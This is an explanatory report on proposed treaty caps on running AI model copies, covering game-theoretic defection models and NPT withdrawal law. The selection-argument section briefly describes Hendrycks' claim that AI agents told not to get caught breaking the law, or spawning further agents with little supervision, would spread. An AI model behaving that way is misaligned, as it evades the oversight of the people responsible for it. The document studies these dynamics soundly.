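# Withdrawal, hedging and erosion in agreements that cap AI copies

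## What a cap on AI copies would be, and the ways it could fail

A cap on AI copies is an agreed upper limit on how many instances of AI models a state or a firm may run at the same time. It would resemble a ceiling on warheads in an arms treaty. Each party would limit something it could build more of, on condition that the others do the same. No treaty contains such a cap, so nobody can observe how well one holds. The nearest evidence comes from the history of nuclear agreements, above all the Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force since 1970), and from recent drafts that would limit the training of AI models. It is hard to judge how well a cap on copies would hold because the reward for breaking it would probably change over time. As AI copies become more useful, a party gains more by running extra ones while everyone else keeps to the limit.

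### One model, many copies

The AI models behind today's chatbots and agents consist of very large collections of numbers, called weights. A developer sets the weights by training, which takes an enormous amount of computation and happens once for each version of a model. The developer then stores them like any other file. To use the model, an operator loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips, which carry out tasks supplied by a person or a program. A copy is one running instance of the model, with its own task and its own record of the work so far. A company with ten thousand agents each fixing a different program is running ten thousand copies. Many copies can run at once from the same stored weights, and dozens may share a single set of chips, so counting copies is different from counting files or machines.

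Starting one more copy takes little time and needs only the computing it uses. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes fast and exact reproduction as one of the most basic features of software, provided that hardware is available. In practice, hardware limits the number of copies, because every copy takes up a share of some chip's memory and working time, and few companies can make the chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants states to prohibit superhuman AI, writes in its *Summary* of a draft AI treaty that NVIDIA designs most of the chips and TSMC fabricates them on machines that only ASML builds. The chips also need electricity and cooling, so a data centre's power supply limits how many copies it can run.

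A state needs a model's weights to run any copies of it, but once it has them, only chips and power limit the number. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell use of the model, while others publish them for anyone to download. A state that steals weights can run copies just as well as one that downloads published weights.

A cap would add a legal limit to these physical ones, and it would bind only a party that could otherwise run more copies than the cap allows. A cap of one million copies would not constrain a state with enough chips for only 50,000.

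### The selection argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, gave an early version of the argument for controlling how AIs multiply. Biology limits human population growth, because a couple can have only about one child a year and a child takes some fifteen years to mature. Motivation limits it too, because most people do not try to have as many children as they could. Bostrom argued that neither limit would hold for software minds. A copy is complete the moment it starts, and he thought such a population might double in days or less. If a few agents want to multiply and the rest do not, the copies of those few will want to as well, so their share of the population will rise with every round of copying.

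As a hypothetical example of how quickly this could happen, suppose one agent in a hundred belongs to a type that doubles in number every week, while the other ninety-nine belong to a type that doubles every two weeks. The ratio of fast to slow copiers starts at 1 to 99 and doubles every two weeks, so the fast type becomes the majority after a little more than thirteen weeks. The agents' values affect this result only by changing how much they copy.

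That indifference to values worried Bostrom. The winners might be minds that had handed over so many functions to specialised modules that they were no longer conscious, or conscious minds that did nothing but work. Minds that made time for friendship or play might die out, or survive as a shrinking fraction of a population that had taken nearly all the resources. Bostrom did not predict this, but he argued that nobody has good reason to be confident that evolution, left alone, would go better.

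In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) applied the argument to the AI agents that companies and armed forces adopt. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and different variants spread at different rates. AI agents seem able to meet all three, since developers build different agents, derive new ones from old ones and imitate whatever succeeds. Hendrycks then added a claim about values that is not part of the arithmetic. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so the less scrupulous agent will tend to do better and spread further. For this reason, he expected the most influential agents to behave selfishly, whether or not anyone intended it.

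The argument's assumptions about AI are easier to question than its arithmetic, which is hard to dispute. A million copies of one model start out identical, and Bostrom himself thought that error-checking could reduce copying mistakes to almost nothing. The variation would have to come from competing developers, from customers who adapt agents to their own purposes, or from what agents learn as they work. If companies and their customers decide which agents to run, useful agents will spread, and that need not be bad. Hendrycks granted that usefulness helps an agent spread, but replied that merely appearing useful helps as well, and that firms under competitive pressure will check less and less. The argument is therefore strongest for a world in which many developers' agents start further agents with little supervision, and a good deal weaker where a handful of companies run almost everything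 from a few files of weights.

Even where the argument holds, it does not lead directly to a limit on numbers. Bostrom's own remedies were taxes and subsidies that favour some kinds of mind over others, perhaps with a ban on the most dangerous kinds. A numerical cap would stop the population from growing, but selection could continue because an operator can delete one copy and start a more profitable one in its place. Shulman and Bostrom expected economic pressure to encourage this turnover, with new minds replacing "obsolete" ones on the same hardware. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively offers a more direct case for regulating quantity. If anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either restrict their production or give up the rule of one person, one vote. A basic income open to every such mind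 would also require limits on reproduction in the short run.

Bostrom's paper is most relevant to treaties where it discusses who could impose limits. A country that restrained only its own population of digital minds would fall behind countries that did not, and selection would resume among countries. It might foresee this and drop its restraint early. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could succeed, and he counted a stable alliance of leading powers as one form of singleton. An international cap on copies would be a narrow attempt at such an alliance. The competition that makes a cap desirable would also strain it, because parties that hold back give up an advantage to any party that does not.

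### What existing texts limit

The best-known international statement on AI replication does not limit the number of copies. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (IDAIS, 2024) came out of a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. Its first red line rules out AI systems that can replicate or upgrade themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. The signatories listed on the IDAIS website include Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The World Economic Forum (2025) took up the idea, giving unauthorised self-replication as an example of behaviour to rule out. Both texts concern permission, so a company whose managers knowingly start ten million copies would violate neither.

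The most detailed draft treaties limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. MIRI's draft of November 2025, for instance, would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Such a ceiling restrains how capable new models become, but by itself it lets everyone run as many copies of a permitted model as their hardware allows. Drafters have reason to prefer limiting training, since a large run ties up many chips for a long time, whereas copies can start and stop within minutes in many different buildings. Because the drafts limit training rather than copies, any conclusion drawn from them about a cap on copies is an inference.

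Governments have accepted much less than the drafters propose. In September 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) warned that the most advanced models pose serious risks to safety and security. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed the call. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it asked for mandatory testing and raised the possibility of an international oversight body.

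The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. According to the text in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models, better sharing of information about serious incidents, and independent evaluation. Developers also commit to building mechanisms for shutting down models within their control. The text does not cap copies or training compute, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, noted that it sets no shared risk limits. She counted six signatory states, while the Dutch government lists nine. Neither list includes the United States or China, and a cap on copies without them would leave out the two countries that lead in AI.

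### Two states with a million copies each

Suppose two states, A and B, sign an agreement that allows each to run up to one million AI copies. The limit could fail or change in several ways that are easy to confuse.

A might cheat by reporting one million copies in its registered data centres while running another 300,000 in a building that B does not know about. This is a *covert violation*, in which A secretly breaks the rules while remaining a party and continues to benefit from B's restraint.

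*Withdrawal* means leaving openly. A announces that it is leaving, waits out the notice period (the time before the withdrawal takes effect) and then starts two million extra copies in full view. If the agreement has an exit clause and A follows it, A has broken no rule. A might also leave openly without giving the notice the clause requires. B would then have a legal complaint, but it would at least know that A had left.

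In *hedging*, A runs exactly one million copies but deliberately keeps the option of running more. It builds enough chips and power stations for three million and has its engineers rehearse the expansion. A's breakout time is how long it would take to get the forbidden capability after deciding to break the limit. Once hedging has made that time very short, A is a threshold state, a term from the study of states that stop just before building a nuclear bomb. Spare capacity alone does not prove hedging, because A's firms might have bought the same chips for weather forecasting or film effects. That would be *latency*, a capability to break the limit that A has built up for other reasons. B can count chips from outside far more easily than it can establish what A intends to do with them.

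*Erosion* can happen without either state deciding to evade the cap. Suppose both keep to one million copies, but after two years of technical progress each copy does ten times as much work. Each state then has the labour of ten million copies from the year they signed, yet the agreement is still in force and both governments can truthfully report full compliance.

Finally, A and B might agree to raise the limit to two million. *Renegotiation*, a change of terms by consent, is not a failure in itself, and it may save an agreement whose limit has become pointless or unbearable. But it may also make the agreement meaningless, particularly if B consents only because A has threatened to leave. The parties could settle some of this in advance by including a relaxation condition, an agreed test that allows a higher limit once someone meets it, such as proof that a new safety method works.

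An inspectorate that counted copies perfectly would catch the hidden 300,000, but it would have nothing to report when a state hedges, the limit becomes outdated or a state lawfully withdraws. Better verification, the focus of much discussion of AI agreements, would therefore solve only part of the problem. The cases also affect one another. A state that has hedged for years can gain far more by withdrawing than one that starts from nothing, and its partner, knowing this, may give way in a renegotiation.

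### Why the temptation would grow

The *defection payoff* is what a party expects to gain by exceeding the cap while others still keep to it. Two trends would tend to raise it. Each copy does more valuable work as models improve, and the same hardware runs more copies as software becomes more efficient. Suppose that A's cap is 1 million copies, that its chips could run 1.2 million, and that each copy earns $10,000 a year above its running costs. Exceeding the cap would let A run 200,000 extra copies and earn another $2 billion a year. If each copy then needed half as much hardware and earned twice as much, the same chips could run 2.4 million copies, and the 1.4 million above the cap would earn $28 billion a year. The payoff would grow fourteenfold, even though capacity and earnings per copy had only doubled, because all the added capacity lies above the fixed cap. Newer chips would raise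 the payoff further; Shulman and Bostrom note that the cost of computing hardware, relative to its performance, has fallen enormously over time.

The sum assumes that an extra copy is worth as much as a permitted one. It may be worth less, since A will already have put its first million copies on the most profitable tasks. It may be worth more in a military or technological contest, because A would care about its lead over B, which is still running one million.

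## How a growing defection payoff can break a stable agreement

A state that exceeds the cap risks losing the agreement, because its rival will probably stop observing the cap once it finds out, and both will then be back in the race they had hoped to avoid. The agreement is stable as long as each party expects to lose more from this than it would gain by cheating, so a large defection payoff is not enough by itself to break it. Game theorists have expressed this comparison in several formulas, which can be used to work out what happens when the gain from cheating grows every year.

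### When cheating pays

Aarne and Petrie (2025) give one of the simplest versions in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They propose building security processors into AI chips so that a state could prove to its rivals what its chips have been doing. In an appendix, they model whether two rival powers would keep to an agreement on AI development and deployment that relied on such chips. Each power can keep cooperating or defect by covertly violating the agreement to get ahead in AI. Once the other side detects the violation, it abandons the agreement too, and an unrestricted race begins.

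In Aarne and Petrie's model, U(C) is the value of the agreement to each side while both keep to it, which they set at 1 as the unit of measurement. U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, so a U(W) of 2 means that a state values dominance twice as highly as continued cooperation. P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in disaster for both sides, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI systems. P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it defects first. Losing the race and catastrophe both have a value of 0.

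A defector collects U(W) only if the race avoids catastrophe and the defector then wins it. Its expected payoff is therefore the product of three numbers, and cooperation is stable as long as

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie think it reasonable to put U(W) at no more than 1.5 and P(doom) at no less than 0.1. At those limits, the agreement holds while P(W|D) stays below 0.74. A state would therefore need odds of about three to one in its favour before cheating made sense, and they doubt that a state would have such odds under good verification. If the other side notices quickly, the two start the race almost level and P(W|D) is close to one half, but a long head start raises it.

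The figure for danger is based on some evidence. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie chose a higher figure because an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous and could also cause lesser disasters. The figure of 1.5 is closer to a guess. They estimate that U(W) would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount, and near 1 for a state content with what it already has.

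### A larger prize under the same inspections

Applying the model to a cap on copies is an inference. If each copy does more valuable work every year, a state that runs far more copies than anyone else gains more from its lead, so U(W) rises. The table shows the effect.

| Value of winning, U(W) | Highest tolerable chance of winning after defecting first, if P(doom) is 0.1 | P(doom) above which defecting never pays |
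|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

Suppose that inspectors do equally good work every year and hold P(W|D) at 0.6. At signing, with U(W) at 1.5, a party can expect 0.81 from defecting, less than the 1 it gets from cooperating. The agreement breaks when U(W) passes about 1.85, because defecting then has the higher expected payoff.

Better inspections would postpone the break, but only up to a point. Even if B noticed every violation immediately, A would still have an even chance of winning the race that followed. With P(W|D) at one half and P(doom) at 0.1, A would do better by defecting once U(W) exceeds about 2.2, however good detection becomes.

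A high enough risk of catastrophe, P(doom), makes defecting a bad bet even for a state that is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie mistakenly give this threshold as 1/U(W). Setting P(W|D) to 1 in their own inequality gives 1 − 1/U(W), the formula behind the last column of the table. The two expressions agree only when U(W) is 2. As U(W) grows, the printed threshold falls, but the risk needed to deter a defector actually rises. For example, if U(W) is 3, P(doom) is 0.4 and P(W|D) is 0.9, the printed threshold is 0.33, so the agreement looks safe, yet a defector can expect a payoff of 1.62.

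Even the corrected threshold slightly overstates how stable the agreement is. As Aarne and Petrie note, a state with an overwhelming lead could slow down and use part of that lead to work on safety, which would lower P(doom) and make defection attractive again.

### The value of future cooperation

The inequality describes a single choice, but a state under a cap would face the same choice every year. A state that cheats stands to lose all future cooperation, so it complies as long as its one-off gain from cheating is smaller than the discounted value of that cooperation. Discounting gives less weight to later benefits. With a discount factor of 0.9, a benefit next year counts for 0.9 of the same benefit this year, and a benefit the year after that counts for 0.81.

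Suppose a cap is worth 1 a year to a state, and cheating once ends it for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, all the future years together are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on, or 9 in total. If cheating at signing would bring a one-off gain of 3, the state does better by complying. But suppose the gain grows by 30% a year while the cap's yearly benefit stays at 1. The gain is 3.9 after one year, then 5.1, 6.6 and 8.6. In year 5 it reaches 11.1, which is more than 9, so the state does better by cheating.

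Making the cap more valuable would not delay cheating for long when the gain from cheating grows this way. If the yearly benefit were 2, future cooperation would be worth 18, and the gain from cheating would pass it in year 7. Impatience would do more harm than the extra benefit could offset. Without that extra benefit, a government with a discount factor of 0.8 would value future cooperation at only 4 and would cheat in year 2.

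### A collapse that everyone can foresee

Both governments can calculate from these figures that the cap will collapse in year 5, so the agreement never begins, even though it could have survived any of its first five years taken alone. In year 4, neither A nor B has any future cooperation left to protect. The gain of 8.6 from cheating then has to exceed only 0 instead of 9, so both cheat. That leaves nothing to protect in year 3, and the same reasoning applies to year 2, year 1 and the day of signing.

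Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. It leads to a standard result in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, note that if two countries play this game a known number of times, the only equilibrium is defection in every round. Their own model has no known last round, because artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks, may arrive in any round with the same probability. Cooperation can then last, provided that AGI is likely to take many rounds and that, until it arrives, the countries are better off when both are cautious than when both rush.

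To keep a cap, the parties need a real chance that the gain will never pass 9. Uncertainty about when it will do so is not enough. If A and B are sure that the gain will have passed 9 by year 12, the agreement unravels from year 12 just as it did from year 5. Suppose instead that each year brings an even chance that the growth stops for good. The cap in the worked case then survives signing and the first year. If the gain is still growing in year 2 and has reached 5.1, it exceeds the value of a possible halt, which is half of 9, or 4.5, so the parties cheat. A cap on copies would thus be easier to maintain among governments that expected AI progress to level off soon, though those governments may be the least likely to want one.

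Backward induction also rests on demanding assumptions. Each party has to do the calculation, believe that the other has done it, and act on a collapse that may be years away. Real governments might well cooperate for a few years first. But they would have reason to prepare for the collapse during those years, and each would see the other preparing.

The collapse depends on the gain from defecting growing while the benefit of the cap stays constant. If both grow at the same rate, the gain stays the same fraction of the value of future cooperation. Suppose both grow by 5% a year. Future cooperation is then worth about 17 at signing, and the gain of 3 is about a sixth of that. Ten years later both figures are 63% higher, so the gain is still about a sixth. (A growth rate of 30% would not work in this example, because the benefit would grow faster than it is discounted and the value of future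 cooperation would be infinite.)

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms developing AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can race, or they can "pace" by advancing only as fast as safety research does. As long as the risk of disaster has a moderate ceiling, permanent pacing can hold if and only if it is worth at least as much to each firm as racing at every capability level they will later reach. If racing is better at even one later level, permanent pacing is impossible today, which is the unravelling argument in another form. But when profits grow exponentially with capability, the values of pacing and racing rise in proportion, so if pacing is worth at least as much as racing at one level, it is at every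 later level too.

Whether a cap on copies would pass depends on its benefit, which is how much better off a state is under the cap than in an unrestrained race. More productive copies do not raise this benefit by themselves, because a state would also have them in a race. The benefit grows only if the race becomes more costly or dangerous as the copies improve.

### Temporary spikes and lasting shifts in power

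The temptation to defect can also rise temporarily. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, analysed this case for companies that tacitly keep their prices high. A firm that undercuts the others takes their customers, and it gains most when demand is high. Its punishment is the loss of future profits, which depend on average demand in later years and so do not rise with this year's boom. In a strong enough boom, the gain exceeds the punishment. The best the group can do is lower its price until undercutting no longer pays, then raise it again when the boom ends. Rotemberg and Saloner found this pattern among American railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s.

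A cap on copies could meet a spike in the same way. Suppose the gain from cheating is normally 3 but jumps to 10 for one year, because a border crisis makes extra copies valuable to the armed forces. Future cooperation is still worth about 9. If A and B both run somewhat more copies that year, cheating adds less to what each already has. If the gain then falls below 9, the agreement survives and the old limit can return after the crisis. A fixed cap would fail that year. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984), an earlier version of the price model, includes firms that can choose only between the full monopoly price and open competition. Their cooperation lapses in every large boom. Because they expect these lapses, future cooperation is worth less to them, so they also cooperate in fewer ordinary years.

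Loosening the cap for a year does little good if the temptation to defect keeps rising each year, as it would with steady progress in AI. Lasting change also creates what scholars of war call the commitment problem. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions two states have some settlement that both would prefer to a costly war. They may still fight if one of them cannot be trusted to keep to the settlement later.

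Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when this happens. Two states divide a benefit every year. Either can use force to lock in a share for good, though fighting destroys part of the benefit. One state is weak now but will become strong, and to keep the peace it must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could seize today. The rising state can hand over all of this year's benefit and promise a share of later years, but nobody will believe a promise to accept less in future than it could then take by force. If this year's benefit and the believable part of the promise fall short of what the rival can seize today, the rival attacks while it still has the advantage. Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the total benefit minus what each side could secure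 by fighting.

In Powell's restatement of Fearon's model of preventive war, the rising state's chance of winning a war is about to increase by Δ, and fighting destroys a fraction d of what is at stake. If the states care enough about the future, the declining one attacks when Δ × (1 − d) is greater than d. For example, if war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the declining state attacks to prevent a rise of more than 25 percentage points. The same total rise might pass peacefully if it came in small yearly steps, since the states could adjust their bargain each time.

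In an agreement that caps AI copies, the commitment problem can make the party that is falling behind the one likely to break it. Suppose A and B each run one million copies, but A's are improving much faster. A's defection payoff is growing, though A may be sincere when it says it will stay. B can see that in three years A will be strong enough to leave and dictate terms. A cannot bind its future government, so B has a reason to leave the agreement now, or even to attack A's data centres, before A has done anything wrong. If the shift were slow enough, A could pay B to stay.

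*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to an extreme case, in which one country alone develops superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The essay says that this country would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage. No other country could then punish it for breaking its earlier promises, so it would keep them only if it wanted to. The essay concludes that rivals might go to war before this happened, even though all of them would be better off sharing the gains. A cap on copies would reduce this problem only if it slowed the shift in power, which it might not do if each permitted copy could still become more capable.

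### Softer defeats and smaller breaches

Several of these results depend on simplifications that could be wrong in either direction. Aarne and Petrie count defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, though they concede that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. If defeat is worth 0.5 instead of 0, a defector loses less if the gamble fails. With U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1, the highest tolerable P(W|D) drops from 0.74 to 0.61. But catastrophe could be far worse than the mere absence of cooperation. Counting it as −2, with defeat still at 0.5, raises the figure to 0.83.

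*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds its model around this second possibility. Two states choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and a win by a racing state carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes all and there is little uncertainty about the technology, pausing is the best response to a rival that pauses once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the loser keeps 30% of that value, the threshold drops to 0.8. When the winner takes all and the rival is already racing, pausing makes sense only if the loss exceeds about 8.9 times the value of a safe win. Over a wide range of possible losses, each state would therefore pause if it trusted the other to pause, and race if it did not.

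A softer defeat weakens cooperation in one model and strengthens it in the other because the models differ on what cooperation leads to. In Aarne and Petrie's model, cooperation preserves the balance of power, so a softer defeat makes defection less risky. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a paused contest still has a winner in the end. Racing only improves a state's chance of being that winner, and the improvement matters less when the loser does fairly well. A cap on copies would resemble the first case if it froze the balance between A and B, and the second if it only slowed the contest.

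Another simplification is that defection is all or nothing. A state could exceed a cap of one million by 50,000 copies instead of by a million. If this small breach brings A a twentieth of the full gain, A gains 0.43 in year 4 of the worked case. If B responds in proportion, by giving up a twentieth of its own restraint, A loses a twentieth of 9, or 0.45, which is more than it gained. However, B may prefer to overlook the breach, because ending a valuable agreement would hurt B more than 50,000 extra copies do. A threat to end the agreement is believable against a large violation but much less so against a small one, so states might erode the cap in small steps well before year 5.

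### If the danger grows with the prize

The calculations so far have held P(doom) at 0.1 while increasing the prize, U(W). Abraham and colleagues also treat danger and reward as independent, and list this among the limitations of their model. More capable AI might well be both more valuable and more dangerous, but the danger would have to rise steeply to offset the larger prize. To keep the highest tolerable P(W|D) at 0.74, P(doom) would have to rise from 0.10 to about 0.33 as U(W) rose from 1.5 to 2, and to 0.55 at a U(W) of 3. The relevant P(doom) is the one governments believe, even if it is wrong.

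If perceived danger did rise fast enough, backward induction could favour restraint. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same two economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that push a technology forward, with every further step risking a disaster for both. Either firm can stop for good, and the other sees it at once. Eventually they reach a level beyond which a firm continuing alone would rather stop. A firm that stops at that level knows that its rival will follow immediately, so neither goes any further. The firms reason back from the end, as parties do when a cap unravels, but here they foresee that the last firm will want to stop.

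A cap on copies would fit this model badly, because stopping is irreversible in the model, whereas a state that shuts down 300,000 copies can start them again the same afternoon. The firms also need to see quickly that the other has stopped. With slow enough detection, endless racing becomes an equilibrium, and if each firm thinks it likely that the other is a reckless type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives detection a similar role. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if firms can observe each other's new capabilities within a certain time. At low levels, pacing fails however short the delay, and at high levels it can survive any delay.

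Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived danger is rising. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures; the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year; and a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. These are signs of concern, but none shows a government giving up an advantage because of it. Recognising a danger also does not always lead to restraint. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that once a market exceeds a critical size, firms race towards AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

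A limit on copies also has a weakness that a limit on training may not share. The danger in these models comes mostly from the race to build more capable systems, and a government might think it much safer to run another 300,000 copies of a model its own laboratories have already tested. If it put P(doom) at 0.02 and U(W) at 2, it would keep to the cap only while its chance of winning after defecting first stayed below 0.51, barely above the even chance it would have in a race from a level start.

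## The right to withdraw: Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea's exit

A state that expects to do better without a cap on copies can leave the agreement instead of cheating, and most arms treaties let it do so lawfully. But withdrawal is public, so rivals can respond at once, and the state loses the head start that makes covert cheating attractive in Aarne and Petrie's model. A right to withdraw therefore gives a state little extra reason to abandon the cap, unless it can prepare to leave while still a member.

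The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five states as nuclear powers, and every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects those members' nuclear sites. Only North Korea withdrew in the treaty's first half-century, and when it left, it already had most of what it needed to build a bomb.

### What Article X.1 requires

The first sentence of Article X.1 gives each party the right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty", which treats the right as one states already have. A party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty", have jeopardised its country's "supreme interests". The events must therefore concern nuclear weapons and their spread, so a trade dispute would not count. They must also have jeopardised those interests already. Nielsen and Simpson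 (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, record that Brazil wanted to include circumstances that "may arise" and "may affect" a country's supreme interest, and Nigeria developments "likely to jeopardize" national interests. The drafters accepted neither change.

The other two sentences set out the procedure for withdrawing. The departing state must give three months' notice to all other parties and to the UN Security Council. The notice must include a statement of the events that, in the state's view, have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state does not have to show that it has obeyed the treaty so far, hand back anything it received as a member, or obtain anyone's consent.

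If a cap on copies had the same clause, A could leave after discovering that B had hidden a data centre, or after a country outside the agreement had started ten million copies. A would have a weaker case if extra copies had simply become more profitable, because steady progress is hardly an extraordinary event. But A would decide for itself whether the clause applied, and it could always describe a rival's progress as a danger to its supreme interests.

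### The test-ban model

The first sentence of the clause comes from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground. George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev helped negotiate the NPT for the American and Soviet sides. They write in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005) that the Americans and British first proposed a list of specific grounds for leaving the test ban, including a violation by another party and nuclear tests by a country that had not joined. Under this proposal, a departing state could also have called a conference of all parties to assess the situation.

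The American negotiators expected some senators to insist on a right to resume testing if China, which was not going to join, tested a bomb above ground, as it did in 1964. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, thought that any state could leave a treaty that had come to threaten its supreme interests. He also wanted to avoid any wording that hinted at China. The phrase "extraordinary events" suited both sides because it covered a Chinese test without mentioning one.

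When the Americans proposed a similar clause for the NPT, the Soviets replied that states could leave anyway, and that spelling out one route might suggest there were no others. The Americans again cited the Senate. They also needed West Germany and Italy to join. Both countries could have built nuclear weapons, and they worried that NATO might one day dissolve and leave them unprotected. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, named the end of NATO and the outbreak of war as possible grounds for withdrawal. West Germany and Italy also obtained a fixed first term of 25 years. When it ended in 1995, the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

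The two superpowers added two requirements to the test-ban treaty's withdrawal wording, that a departing state notify the Security Council and that it give its reasons. Brazil objected that the Council should have no role in the process of leaving a treaty, and Romania objected that a government's reasons were its own affair. The Soviet delegate answered that the other parties ought to hear the reasons from the departing state itself, and that hearing them would also help the Council do its work. Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who wrote a history of the negotiations, called the additions a brake on hasty withdrawal that left the basic right intact.

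The negotiators mostly discussed cases in which a law-abiding state left because another state had broken the treaty or had armed outside it. Nielsen and Simpson found little sign that anyone had considered that a state might break the treaty and then leave.

### Rules for a treaty with no exit clause

A treaty's drafters could also say nothing about withdrawal, in which case the general law of treaties applies. Its main rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), most of which lawyers regard as custom that binds even states outside it. Under Article 54, a state may leave a treaty as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 allows a party to leave only if the parties meant to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The departing party must give at least twelve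 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT.

Under Article 62, a state can rely on a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. It cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. If another party objects, Article 65 requires the parties to seek a settlement by peaceful means such as negotiation or arbitration.

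A state that wanted to escape a cap on copies would probably get little help from Article 62. States would negotiate a cap because AI was growing more useful, so they could hardly claim later that they had not foreseen this. Progress in AI would not transform the obligation either. A limit of one million copies is the same obligation in year 10 as in year 1, even if a state gives up far more by keeping to it. If states want to be able to leave for this reason, they will have to write an exit clause.

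Under Article 70, a state that withdraws no longer has to perform the treaty, but it keeps the obligations that arose while it was a member. If A had run 300,000 illegal copies in the year before it withdrew, B could still hold A responsible for that breach.

### Who judges the reasons

Bunn and Timerbaev argue that the right to leave the NPT is conditional. They reason from Article 54 that if a state may leave only as the treaty provides, it must meet the treaty's standard, which requires extraordinary events that concern the spread of nuclear weapons and have endangered the state's supreme interests. The drafters also deliberately required a withdrawing state to send its reasons to the Security Council, and Bunn and Timerbaev see little point in that requirement if nobody could find the reasons inadequate. Because the UN Charter empowers the Council to deal with threats to the peace, they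 conclude that it could delay a dangerous withdrawal, forbid it or attach conditions.

Bunn made a stronger version of the case in *NPT Withdrawal*, written with John Rhinelander, a lawyer who had advised the American delegation in earlier arms talks with the Soviet Union. They argue that every party, by accepting the clause, has agreed in advance that the Council may act against its withdrawal. They add that the Council can still act after the three months have passed.

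The opposing view rests on the words "if it decides" and "it regards", which let the departing state judge its own case. Nielsen and Simpson, who take this view, conclude that a state must act in good faith and have real grounds, and that the Council may examine and condemn those grounds but cannot veto the withdrawal. The United States told a conference of NPT members in 2005 that withdrawal remained a sovereign right, which Bunn and Timerbaev thought inconsistent with its position in the 1960s.

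The negotiating record gives the conditional view less support than its defenders suggest. Bunn and Timerbaev quote Egypt's statement that withdrawal should not be a matter of "absolute discretionary power" as an endorsement of the American-Soviet wording. But Egypt said this in March 1966, well before the joint drafts of August 1967, and it wanted a stricter rule that made withdrawal depend on a breach of the treaty or on a third state supplying nuclear weapons. The final text contains neither condition.

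The two views differ less in practice than they appear to. Bunn and Rhinelander accept that the Council's authority comes from the Charter. The Council could therefore act against a dangerous withdrawal even if Article X did not mention it, and against a state that had never joined the NPT. The clause gives the Council early warning and a written explanation. To act on them, the Council needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from any of its five permanent members. A similar procedure would be of little use for a cap on AI copies, because the United States and China, the two countries whose departure would matter most, could each veto any action against themselves.

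### Why states offer one another a way out

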